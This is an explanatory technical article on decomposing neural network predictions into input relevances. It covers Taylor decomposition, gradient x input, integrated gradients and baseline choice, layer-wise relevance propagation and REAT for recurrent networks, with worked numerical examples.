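# Splitting a neural network's output into input contributions: direct and layer-by-layer relevance decomposition

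## What does it mean to split a prediction into contributions from the input?

Relevance decomposition explains a single prediction of a neural network by writing the network's output for one input, such as the score for "boat" on a photograph, as a sum with one term for each part of the input. The parts are pixels in an image, and words or tokens (the word pieces on which a language model operates) in a text. Each term is the *relevance* of its part, positive if the part raised the score and negative if it lowered it. Researchers usually display the terms as a heatmap over the input. One motive for the method is that high accuracy on a test set does not show how a network arrives at its answers. That accuracy may rest on artefacts in the data, a concern that *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) raises at the start.

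### Networks, logits and gradients

A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers. A neuron multiplies each number computed in the layer below (an *activation*) by a *weight*, adds the products and a constant called the *bias*, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. Much of the theory of relevance assumes that this function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Decomposition takes place after training has set the weights and biases, and it does not change them.

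The following network is small enough to work through by hand, and later calculations use it again. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons (neurons between input and output) and one output:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2+b),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(2x_1-0.5x_2),\qquad f=2h_1-h_2.$$

The input is fixed at $x=(1,2)$. With $b=0$, the hidden neurons are $h=(3,1)$ and the output is $f=5$. With $b=-1$, they are $h=(2,1)$ and the output is $f=3$. It is unclear how to divide the output between the inputs, because the first input raises it through $h_1$ and lowers it through $h_2$, and changing the bias lowers it by 2 even though the inputs stay the same.

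The last layer of a classifier computes one raw score, or *logit*, per class, and that of a language model computes one per possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_C$ into probabilities, $y_c=e^{z_c}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$. Most methods decompose the logit rather than the probability, because the probability of a class also depends on the logits of all the other classes. For example, a word can raise the probability of "positive review" just by lowering the logit of "negative review". We therefore use $f(x)$ for the logit of one chosen class or token, and the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) follows the same convention.

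The *gradient* is the list of derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Each derivative is the rate at which the score changes when $x_i$ changes very slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm also used in training, computes all of them in a single pass from the output back to the input. It multiplies the local derivatives along each path through the network and adds up the products.

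### The linear case, and what goes wrong after it

If the model is linear, $f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i$, the output is already a sum with one term per feature, so the contribution of feature $i$ is $w_i x_i$. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) note in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* that this choice is intuitive because a feature gets a high score only if it is present in the input and the model gives it weight.

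Even in a linear model, the terms $w_i x_i$ do not sum to the output if there is a bias $b$. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) handles this by adding an equal share of the bias, $b/V$, to the term for each of the $V$ input features. The contributions then sum to the output, but the equal split is a convention, because nothing in the model connects the bias to any feature.

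When the function is nonlinear, the problem is no longer limited to a constant. Sarpong and Commey use the example $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, where the output is 1. Setting either feature to zero reduces the output to 0, so by this test each feature accounts for the entire score, and their contributions add up to twice the score. Giving each feature half makes the contributions add up to the output. But someone who compares $(1,1)$ with $(1,0)$ rather than with $(0,0)$ will credit the whole output to $x_2$, since only $x_2$ differs. Sarpong and Commey regard both answers as valid, each relative to its own point of comparison.

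A single ReLU neuron can have the same problem as a product. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ equals $x_1x_2$ when each input is 0 or 1, so removing features at these points leads to the same double counting.

Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a more general version. One might reasonably want the scores for any group of features to add up to the drop in output when the whole group is set to zero. Each of the five methods they studied satisfies this condition for groups of every size only if the model is linear or behaves linearly on the task. Their intuition is that one number per feature leaves too few degrees of freedom to describe how features interact. A decomposition of a nonlinear network therefore always omits some information, and the methods differ partly in what they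 omit.

### Sensitivity is a different question

A feature's importance can mean the score's *sensitivity* to it, which is how much the score would move if the feature changed a little. The gradient measures this. Importance can also mean the feature's *contribution*, or how much of the present score it accounts for, which is what decomposition is meant to calculate.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with an investment example. Capital after ten years is $C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the sums placed in two investments. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the final capital if it goes into the second. Suppose the investor puts \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second. The final capital is \$115,000, of which the first investment contributes \$105,000 and the second \$10,000. (The paper gives the second contribution as \$1,000,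 evidently a slip, since its own total requires \$10,000.) The first investment therefore contributes more even though the second has the larger derivative, and both rankings are correct.

The same gap appears in image heatmaps. In a photograph of a scooter shown by Samek and colleagues, sensitivity analysis highlights stretches of empty street. Nothing there looks like a scooter, but painting motorbike-like shapes onto the street would raise the score, and sensitivity measures the effect of such changes. Their decomposition of the same prediction highlights the scooter-like structures. One picture proves little about which heatmaps are better in general, but it does show that neither method approximates the other. Montavon and colleagues make the same point with a car detector. Sensitivity analysis addresses what would make the image more or less of a car, while decomposition addresses "what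 makes this image a car?"

If the sensitivity score of feature $i$ is the squared derivative $(\partial f/\partial x_i)^2$, a common choice, the scores sum to the squared length of the gradient. This sum measures how steep the function is at $x$, and Bach and colleagues observe that it has no direct relationship to the value $f(x)$. The function can be nearly flat around an image that the network classifies with high confidence. They add that the gradient at $x$ need not point toward a nearby input on which the classifier is undecided, and may point toward a local peak where the prediction is the same as at $x$.

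None of this makes sensitivity useless. Someone who wants to fool a classifier with a tiny change to the image needs exactly the gradient.

### Conservation

What ties the contributions to the score is the requirement that they add up to it:

$$\sum_i R_i = f(x),$$

where $R_i$ is the relevance of feature $i$. This is *conservation*. The same idea goes by other names. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan call it completeness in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), game theorists call it efficiency, and for a method named DeepLIFT the term is "summation to delta". Several of these versions have a *baseline* $x'$, a reference input that stands for missing information, such as a black image. The scores then add up to the difference $f(x)-f(x')$. The two forms coincide when the baseline has a score of zero, and Sundararajan and colleagues note that for most deep networks one can find a baseline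 with a prediction close to zero.

Measuring contributions from zero makes sense for the kind of classifier Bach and colleagues had in mind, which predicts that an object is present when $f(x)>0$ and absent when $f(x)<0$. Zero is then the point of maximal uncertainty, and explaining $f(x)$ means explaining how far the input has moved from it. This justification is weaker for a softmax classifier with many classes, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a logit of zero has no particular meaning. One remedy is to decompose the difference between two logits, which is zero exactly when the network assigns both options the same probability. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) does this for verb forms by explaining the logit of the predicted number, singular or plural,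 minus the logit of the other.

Conservation lets a researcher add up the scores over any region, because they are shares of one total. The three colour channels of a pixel give one pixel score, and the pixels inside a bounding box give a score for the object. Samek and colleagues compared the relevance inside and outside the box for the twenty categories of an image dataset. For aeroplanes and sheep, most of the relevance lay on the object, whereas for chairs and sofas much more of it lay on the surroundings. Conservation also matters when somebody uses the model's output as a number and not merely to pick the top class; Sundararajan and colleagues mention a model that sets insurance premiums. However, more than one decomposition can satisfy conservation, and Bach and colleagues warned from the outset that scores can do so without being meaningful.

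### Two families of methods

Bach and colleagues set two ways of obtaining such a sum side by side, and the two families of methods take their shape from that paper. (The propagation idea itself is a little older. Montavon and colleagues credit Landecker and co-workers with having used it on hierarchical networks.)

*Direct decomposition* assigns relevance to the input in one step, with no relevances for the layers in between. In the version of Bach and colleagues, one looks for a *root point* $x_0$, an input close to $x$ at which the function is zero, and approximates the function by its first-order Taylor expansion there:

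$$f(x)\approx\sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x_0)\,(x_i-x_{0,i}).$$

The relevance of a feature is the slope at the root point times the feature's distance from that point. The sum is only approximate, because the expansion drops the higher-order terms. Other direct methods start from the last hidden state instead of treating the network as a single function. *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2019) does this for recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and update a state vector at each step. Its method, REAT, writes the final state as a sum with one term per word.

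*Layer-by-layer decomposition* starts at the output, where the relevance is simply $f(x)$, and hands it down. Every neuron distributes its relevance among the neurons that feed it, according to a *propagation rule*, and the process repeats until it reaches the input. The main method of this kind is *layer-wise relevance propagation*, or LRP. It asks for more than conservation at the input, namely that the relevances in every layer add up to the score:

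$$f(x)=\dots=\sum_{j} R_j^{(l+1)}=\sum_{i} R_i^{(l)}=\dots=\sum_i R_i^{(1)}.$$

Montavon and colleagues compare this *layer-wise conservation* to current in an electrical circuit, where whatever flows into a node also flows out, so the total is the same at both ends. Layer-wise conservation therefore implies conservation, but the reverse does not hold, because a direct method can produce scores that sum correctly at the input without defining any for the hidden layers. LRP also needs no root point or other second input. But Bach and colleagues define it by constraints rather than by an algorithm, so the name covers many rules that give different results.

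The families differ in how they define a score. A direct method defines it through the whole function or the final state, while a layer-by-layer method such as LRP defines it through a chain of local rules. Running backwards through the network does not distinguish LRP, because the derivatives in a direct method come from backpropagation, which does the same. Ancona and colleagues prove that a common form of LRP equals the input multiplied by a modified gradient, in which the ratio of output to input replaces the derivative at each nonlinearity. Arras and colleagues compute LRP in a similar way for transformers, the architecture behind current language models, by altering a few layers so that ordinary automatic differentiation returns the relevances.

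### A disputed border

In their survey *Explainability for Large Language Models*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) use the same two families and cite the recurrent-network method of Du and colleagues as direct, but they group Taylor-type methods with LRP as layer-by-layer. This seems to contradict the one-step expansion above, but they are referring to deep Taylor decomposition, a later technique that expands the function piece by piece through the layers. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) reports tests of the deep version against the "standard" one-step version as two separate methods. Both families use Taylor expansions, so a method with "Taylor" in its name could belong to either.

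*Gradient × input*, which multiplies each input value by the derivative of the output with respect to it, is harder to classify. Zhao and colleagues class it as a gradient-based method, separate from decomposition. Arras and colleagues go further and deny that it decomposes the logit, because in their view gradient-based scores explain the logit's derivatives rather than the logit itself. They also leave out integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, although its scores do add up to $f(x)-f(x')$.

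Whether gradient × input decomposes the output depends on the network. The objection is fair for transformers, where nothing guarantees that the products sum to the logit. In the linear model, however, the products are the terms $w_i x_i themselves$. Montavon and colleagues show that the sum is also exact for ReLU networks without biases, where multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number.

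## How can scores be computed from the whole function in one step?

A direct method uses only the values and derivatives of the function $f$, so two networks that compute the same function get the same scores even if their layers are arranged differently. For each feature, the methods below all multiply a slope by a distance. They differ in where they take the slope and which point they measure the distance from.

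### Taylor decomposition at a root point

For any reference point $x_0$, a Taylor expansion splits the score into three parts:

$$f(x)=f(x_0)+\sum_d \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_d}(x_0)\,(x_d-x_{0,d})+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ collects the second-order and higher terms. The sum in the middle already has one term per feature. The other two parts belong to no single feature, and the conditions that Bach and colleagues place on $x_0$ serve to get rid of them. At a root point the first part vanishes. If $x_0$ is also close to $x$, then $\varepsilon$ should be small, because the error of a first-order expansion shrinks faster than the distance. What remains is the middle sum, and its terms are the relevances $R_d$.

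At $x=(1,2)$ both hidden neurons of the example network are active, so the ReLUs have no effect near this point. With $b=0$ the function there is $2(x_1+x_2)-(2x_1-0.5x_2)=2.5\,x_2$, because $x_1$ cancels out. The nearest root point is $(1,0)$. Multiplying the derivatives there, $(0,\,2.5)$, by the distances, $(0,2)$, gives relevances of $(0,5)$. With $b=-1$ the local formula becomes $2.5\,x_2-2$, which is zero at $x_2=0.8$. The root point moves to $(1,\,0.8)$, so the distance in $x_2$ falls to 1.2 and the relevances are $(0,3)$. In both cases the relevances sum exactly to the output.

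They do so because a ReLU network is piecewise linear and each root point lies on the same linear piece as the input. If the root point lies on another piece, the method can fail completely. For example, $(0,\,0.5)$ is also a root when $b=-1$, but both hidden neurons are off there, so all derivatives are zero. The relevances are then $(0,0)$ for an output of 3, and the whole score is in $\varepsilon$.

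The neglected terms are a problem for smooth functions too. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* points out that most of them involve several pixels at once, so it is hard to say which pixel should get them. Take the product $x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ again. Its expansion around $(0,0)$ has only a second-order term, so both features score zero. Expanding around $(0,1)$ gives the scores $(1,0)$, and expanding around $(1,0)$ gives $(0,1)$. These last two root points are equally near to the input. Bach and colleagues suggest averaging over such ties, which here gives each feature a score of one half.

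### Finding a root point

In a network with thousands of inputs, nobody can find the root by inspection. Bach and colleagues describe a line search that starts from unlabelled test data and takes a candidate $x'$ whose score has the opposite sign to that of $x$, so that $f(x)f(x')<0$. A continuous function must then be zero somewhere on the line between $x$ and $x'$, and narrowing the interval locates that point. For the example network with $b=-1$, the point $(1,0)$ is a usable candidate because its score is $-2$. Repeated halving tries $x_2=1$ (score 0.5), then 0.5 (score $-0.75$), then 0.75 (score $-0.125$), and closes in on 0.8. Each candidate yields one root, and Bach and colleagues would keep the one with the smallest $\varepsilon$ or average over several good ones.

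A point halfway between two photographs is a double exposure, and the classifier has probably never processed anything like it. Ideally, the root point would be the same photograph with only the object missing. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* illustrates this with a picture in which a building is blurred but the trees and sky are unchanged. To approximate this, it proposes the nearest root, the point that minimises $\|\xi-x\|^2$ subject to $f(\xi)=0$. The search for this point is slow when $f$ is slow to evaluate, and it may fail because the problem is generally not convex.

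A search for the nearest root can succeed and still leave the building clearly visible. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* warns, in its discussion of baselines, that a tiny, carefully designed change to an image can bring the score of a class to zero. The nearest-root criterion selects the smallest change that removes the score, so it may well select a change of this kind.

For a smooth function with a positive score, the gradient at the root $x_0$ nearest to the input $x$ points in the same direction as $x-x_0$. Their elementwise products, which are the relevances, therefore can't be negative, and the heatmap shows no evidence against the class, whatever the network computed. If a function never goes below zero, any root is also a minimum, so if the function is smooth there, its gradient is zero and so is every relevance. For a ReLU, one has to take the slope from the active side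 of the kink. These problems are a large part of the reason for deep Taylor decomposition, which expands the network neuron by neuron.

### Gradient × input

Gradient × input avoids the search by taking the slope at the input itself and measuring the distance from zero:

$$R_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x).$$

It costs one forward and one backward pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. That description also shows why the scores need not add up to the output. Expanding $f$ around $x$ and evaluating the expansion at the zero input gives $f(0)=f(x)-\sum_i R_i+\varepsilon$, and therefore

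$$\sum_i R_i = f(x)-f(0)+\varepsilon.$$

As Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, explain, the method drops both $f(0)$ and the remainder.

In a ReLU network without biases, both are zero because $f(tx)=t\,f(x)$ for every positive $t$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ at $t=1$ gives $\sum_i x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i=f(x)$. Montavon and colleagues interpret this as a Taylor decomposition whose root point is $x$ scaled down almost to zero. Scaling $x$ this way keeps it on the same linear piece. On the example network with $b=0$, gradient × input gives $(1\cdot 0,\;2\cdot 2.5)=(0,5)$, as before.

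With $b=-1$, the derivatives at $x$ are still $(0,\,2.5)$ and the result is still $(0,5)$, but the output is now 3. The scores therefore sum to 2 more than the output, and because $f(0)=0$, this excess is all remainder. The local formula is $2.5\,x_2-2$, and its derivative does not depend on the constant. In effect, the method attributes to $x_2$ a rise in the output from $-2$ to 3, although the network's actual output at the zero input is 0.

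The slope at the input can also be zero where the function has flattened out. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-neuron network $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 between $x=0$ and $x=1$ and is constant afterwards. At $x=2$ the output is 1, so the single input feature should receive a relevance of 1. Gradient × input gives 0 because the slope there is 0. Taylor decomposition uses the slope of 1 at the root $x_0=0$ and gives $1\cdot(2-0)=2$, which is too high.

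Something similar happens in trained networks. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on artificial 200-letter DNA sequences, where positive sequences contained both the patterns GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they display, gradient × input missed GATA. Their method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, marked both patterns. This is weak evidence of how often gradient × input misses a pattern, because it is a single sequence chosen by the developers of the competing method.

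### Noisy gradients in deep networks

Both methods rely on the slope at a single point, which in a deep network may be a poor guide to the slope at nearby points. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built untrained networks with one input, one output and 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between $-2$ and 2. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivatives looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

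In a plain network, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs provably falls as $1/2^L$ with depth $L$. Each input activates half of the neurons in a layer, but only a quarter are active for both, so the fraction of active paths the two inputs share halves at every layer. After ten layers the correlation is about 0.001. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow the decay greatly. In networks that have them and also rescale their activations, the correlation falls only as $1/\sqrt{L}$. With a small weight on each added layer, the predicted correlation is 0.7 at a depth of 100.

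Balduzzi and colleagues studied why deep networks are hard to train, and they analyzed networks before training. They expect shattering to decrease during training, so $1/2^L$ does not give the noise level of a heatmap for a finished model, particularly a transformer, which has skip connections throughout. Their result still explains why multiplying an image by its gradient can produce speckle, and why two nearly identical images with the same prediction can get different heatmaps.

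One remedy is SmoothGrad, which Koenen and Wright include in their software. It adds random noise to many copies of the input, averages the gradients at those copies, and can then multiply the average by the input. The user has to choose how much noise to add, and the scores are not guaranteed to add up to the output.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients also averages, but along the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input:

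$$R_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

*Towards Explaining Anomalies* (2018) describes the method as a sum of many small first-order Taylor steps. The linear approximation is accurate over a short step, so the remainder that makes a single long step inaccurate approaches zero as the steps get shorter.

The proof that the scores add up takes three lines. Let $g(\alpha)=f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))$ be the score along the line, so that $g(0)=f(x')$ and $g(1)=f(x)$. By the chain rule,

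$$g'(\alpha)=\sum_i (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr).$$

Integrating from 0 to 1 turns the left side into $g(1)-g(0)$, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, and each term on the right into $R_i$. Hence

$$\sum_i R_i=f(x)-f(x').$$

The proof applies to ReLU networks despite their kinks, since it only needs a continuous function that is differentiable almost everywhere. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) also shows that the scores for ReLU networks are the same as those for approximations that replace the ReLU with a smooth function.

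In the one-neuron network that flattens at 1, the slope is 1 for inputs from 0 to 1 and 0 for inputs from 1 to 2. The average slope from 0 to 2 is therefore 1/2, so the relevance is $2\cdot\tfrac12=1$, which is correct.

For the example network with baseline $(0,0)$, the line consists of the points $(\alpha,2\alpha)$. With $b=0$ both hidden neurons are active as soon as $\alpha>0$, the gradient is $(0,\,2.5)$ everywhere, and the relevances are $(0,5)$ once more. With $b=-1$ the sum inside $h_1$ is $3\alpha-1$, so $h_1$ switches on only at $\alpha=1/3$, while $h_2$ is on from the start. The gradient is

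- $(-2,\;0.5)$ for $\alpha<1/3$, where only $h_2$ is active and counts against the output;
- $(0,\;2.5)$ for $\alpha>1/3$, where both are active.

The averages are $\tfrac13(-2)=-\tfrac23$ for the first input and $\tfrac13(0.5)+\tfrac23(2.5)=\tfrac{11}{6}$ for the second. Multiplied by the distances 1 and 2, they give

$$R=\left(-\tfrac23,\;\tfrac{11}{3}\right),$$

which adds up to 3. Taylor decomposition also reached 3 but gave the first input nothing. Its negative score here comes entirely from the first third of the line. At the actual input, a small change in $x_1$ has no effect at all. Anyone who wants to know how the network got from an empty input to this one will count that early stretch as part of the answer, and anyone interested only in the network's behaviour near $x$ will find it a distraction.

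### Steps and paths

In practice a computer replaces the integral with a sum of gradients at $m$ points:

$$R_i\approx (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac1m\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Bigl(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\Bigr).$$

With $m=1$ and a zero baseline, this is gradient × input, as *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) also notes. For the example network with $b=-1$, one step therefore gives $(0,5)$. Ten steps give $(-0.6,\,3.8)$, which sum to 3.2, and a hundred give $(-0.66,\,3.68)$, which sum to 3.02.

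Each step requires a gradient evaluation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the true difference, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation model, which was more strongly nonlinear. They recommend comparing the sum with $f(x)-f(x')$ and adding steps if the two disagree. This check takes little computation, and neither of the other direct methods has an equivalent that more computation can satisfy. It tests only the arithmetic, so the scores can pass even if the baseline is poorly chosen.

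The proof works for any smooth path from $x'$ to $x$, not only the straight line, and different paths give different scores. In the example network with $b=-1$, suppose $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1 before $x_2$ rises from 0 to 2. The output falls to $-2$ and then climbs to 3, so the scores are $(-2,5)$. In the opposite order, the output rises to 2 and then to 3, so the scores are $(1,2)$. Both pairs add up to 3, but the first input's score is negative in one and positive in the other.

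Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line on grounds of symmetry. If two features play interchangeable roles in the function and have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they should get the same score, and the straight line is the only single path that guarantees this. The Shapley value from game theory, which averages over all orders of the features, also treats such features equally. In the example it gives $(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac72)$. The two methods differ much more for $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $(1,3)$ with a zero baseline, where integrated gradients gives the whole score to $x_1$ and the Shapley value splits it equally between the features. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference between the two is "somewhat subjective".

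Their wider claim of uniqueness does not hold as first stated. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that earlier work had found counterexamples, and they prove four corrected versions. Each version shows that integrated gradients is the only method within a class that satisfies a given set of axioms, and the set differs between versions. One set consists of completeness, linearity, a zero score for features that the function ignores, and a monotonicity condition for symmetric features. These theorems help someone who already accepts the axioms and the baseline.

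### The choice of baseline

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) expresses each score as the product of the feature's distance from the baseline and the gradient accumulated on the path from the baseline to the input. A feature therefore gets more weight just for being far from the baseline, and a feature equal to its baseline value gets zero. The review *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) notes that with a black baseline, black pixels can never receive relevance, even when the network recognises an object by its black parts.

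Sundararajan and colleagues require a baseline to convey a complete absence of signal, as well as score near zero. They give the example of a microscope picture minutely altered so that its score for "elephant" is zero. If it were the baseline for a photograph of an elephant, traces of the microscope would appear in the heatmap. Black images and images of pure noise both meet the requirement. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer black because it may show edges more cleanly. Their reason concerns only how the heatmap looks, but a different baseline would also change the scores.

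Expected gradients draws many baselines from the data and averages the results, so the scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over the data. Koenen and Wright present it as a way to address the arbitrary choice of a single baseline. Black pixels can receive relevance because most baselines are not black in the same places. The scores then compare the image with a typical image rather than an empty one.

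*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) samples its baselines from the straight line between $x'$ and $x$. Averaging the scores over these baselines is equivalent to computing a single integral along the line, with more weight on gradients close to $x$. The scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output along the line, instead of $f(x)-f(x')$. With even sampling, the example network with $b=-1$ gives $(-\tfrac19,\,\tfrac{41}{18})$. The sum is $\tfrac{13}{6}$, which is 3 minus the average output of $\tfrac56$. The first input's negative score is a sixth of its former size because it came from the part of the line farthest from $x$.

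According to the 2025 review, Kapishnikov and co-workers found that noise accumulates along the straight path and appears in the heatmap. Their guided version adapts the path to the model. The scores still sum to the difference in output between the path's two ends, as they do for every path.

Integrated gradients assigns zero to every feature when the gradient is zero along the whole path from the baseline to the input. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) constructs such a case, using a ReLU neuron that stays off along the path, and presents the result as a failure of the method. This seems too harsh, because the output is zero at both ends and there is no difference to divide among the features. The example does show that the method assigns nothing to a feature that helps keep a neuron off at both the baseline and the input.

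### Baselines for language models

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers called its *embedding*. Integrated gradients scores each number, and the sum of these scores is the token's relevance. But text has no obvious equivalent of the black image used as a baseline for images. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended the zero vector, reasoning that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so the zero vector can represent a word with no importance. They acknowledged that it does not correspond to any valid text.

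This recommendation looks doubtful for large language models. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) applied integrated gradients with a zero baseline and found that early tokens received far too much influence, which hid "Columbia", the word that decided the prediction. The paper attributes this to points near the baseline, which are unlike anything the model was trained on and have large gradients that dominate the integral. This is a single illustrated case, and its token scores are vector lengths, which discard the signs. The explanation is still plausible, and taking more steps would not help, because a more exact integral contains the same large gradients.

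*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) considers four baselines for RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words: zero, the mask token, the padding token (a filler for short texts), and the mean of all input embeddings. It chooses among them by how close the model's output is to zero. *AxBench* (2025) uses the embedding of a single space as the baseline and applies integrated gradients to the model's internal representations of tokens. It then sums the absolute values of the scores within each token, which gives a usable ranking but breaks conservation.

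*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the strongest case for a particular baseline, the mask embedding. Its model is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens at every position, so the mask embedding comes to mean "no information here" during training. Models that predict each token from the ones before it, as most chat models do, have no such embedding, and zero and padding are both unfamiliar inputs to them. Filling in masks exposes the model to masks and words but not to an even blend of the two, although the paper describes the whole path from mask to word as familiar to the model.

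The baseline also matters inside the network. In *LIG*, Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026) applied integrated gradients separately to the two blocks in each layer of BERT, another masked language model. Tokens exchange information in the attention block, and the MLP block processes each token further. How closely the combined scores matched those for the whole layer depended largely on the baseline for the attention block, while the baseline for the MLP block had little effect. The best attention baseline replaced every token with the one whose output they were explaining. That token is then identical to its own baseline, so it gets a score of zero for its contribution to its own output, like a black pixel against a black image, and they had to estimate its share by other means.

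## How can the final hidden state be written as a sum over input words?

The last step of most text classifiers is linear. A recurrent network that has processed $T$ words ends in a state vector $h_T$, and the logit of class $c$ is $z_c=W_c h_T$, where $W_c$ is the row of output weights for that class. If the state is a sum with one vector per word, $h_T=v_1+\dots+v_T$, then the logit is a sum too:

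$$z_c=W_c v_1+\dots+W_c v_T.$$

The relevance of word $t$ is $W_c v_t$, and conservation follows directly. This approach needs no root point or baseline. All the nonlinear parts of the network are inside the vectors $v_t$, so the difficulty is in choosing them.

### Forgetting in recurrent networks

REAT, the method of Du and colleagues, starts from an update rule that many recurrent networks share:

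$$h_t=a_t\odot h_{t-1}+\tilde h_t,\qquad h_0=0.$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The entries of $a_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and determine how much of the old state survives step $t$. The vector $\tilde h_t$ is the new evidence that the network adds when it processes word $t$. Substituting the rule into itself for a text of three words gives

$$h_3=\tilde h_3+a_3\odot\tilde h_2+a_3\odot a_2\odot\tilde h_1,$$

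which already has one term per word. For a text of any length, the relevance of word $t$ is

$$R_t=W_c\Bigl(\tilde h_t\odot\prod_{k=t+1}^{T}a_k\Bigr).$$

The final hidden state is a sum with one term per input word. Each term is the word's evidence, $h_t-a_t\odot h_{t-1}$, multiplied elementwise by the forgetting factors $a_k$ of all later steps $k>t$. A single forward pass computes all the values in this sum.

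Du and colleagues contrast this with a naive version, $R_t=W_c(h_t-h_{t-1})$, which measures how much the logit would change at step $t$ if it were computed after every word. These scores also add up to the final logit, because neighbouring terms cancel, but they don't account for later steps that may erase part of a word's contribution.

A one-entry state is enough to show the difference. Suppose $W=10$, the new evidence is $(1,\,-0.6,\,0.4)$, $a_2=0.5$, and $a_3=0.8$.

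| Word | New evidence | State after the word | REAT | Naive version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $10\cdot 1\cdot 0.5\cdot 0.8=4$ | 10 |
| 2 | −0.6 | −0.1 | $10\cdot(-0.6)\cdot 0.8=-4.8$ | −11 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.32 | $10\cdot 0.4=4$ | 4.2 |

Both columns add up to the logit, 3.2. In the naive version the first word gets 10, although only 4 of that is left by the end. The second word's $-11$ is the sum of $-6$ from its own evidence and $-5$ from halving the first word's contribution. REAT subtracts lost evidence from the word that contributed it, while the naive version subtracts it from the word where it was lost.

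Du and colleagues call the naive assumption a severe shortcoming, and it is one for anyone who wants to know what the final state still contains. But REAT has a shortcoming too. If the word "but" makes a network discard the first half of a review, REAT gives "but" no relevance for this, even if it determines the prediction.

### Where the retention factors come from

REAT's scores add up to the logit for any values of $a_t$, because the terms cancel as they do in the naive version. Setting every $a_t$ to 1 gives the naive version. Setting every $a_t$ to 0 gives the whole logit to the last word, so the scores in the example become $(0,\,0,\,3.2)$. Conservation therefore can't show that the retention factors are right, and we have to justify them from the architecture.

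For the gated recurrent unit (GRU) the justification is complete. Its update is

$$h_t=u_t\odot h_{t-1}+(1-u_t)\odot g_t,$$

where $g_t$ is a candidate for the new state and $u_t$ is the *update gate*, a vector of numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes afresh at every step. This is the REAT rule with $a_t=u_t$. A bidirectional GRU (BiGRU) runs one GRU forwards through the text and another backwards, and joins their final states. REAT decomposes each direction separately and adds the two results for each word.

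The long short-term memory network (LSTM) fits only approximately. It has a memory cell $c_t$ that obeys the rule, with a forget gate $f_t$ in the role of $a_t$. But the output layer receives $h_t=o_t\odot\tanh(c_t)$, where $o_t$ is a third kind of gate and tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at $-1$ and 1. Du and colleagues in effect drop the curve and use

$$a_t=\frac{f_t\odot o_t}{o_{t-1}}.$$

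The scores still sum to the logit exactly, so the approximation affects only how REAT divides the logit among the input words. The factor can also exceed 1. If an entry of the forget gate is 0.9 while the output gate rises from 0.3 to 0.9, the factor is 2.7, which is hard to interpret as forgetting.

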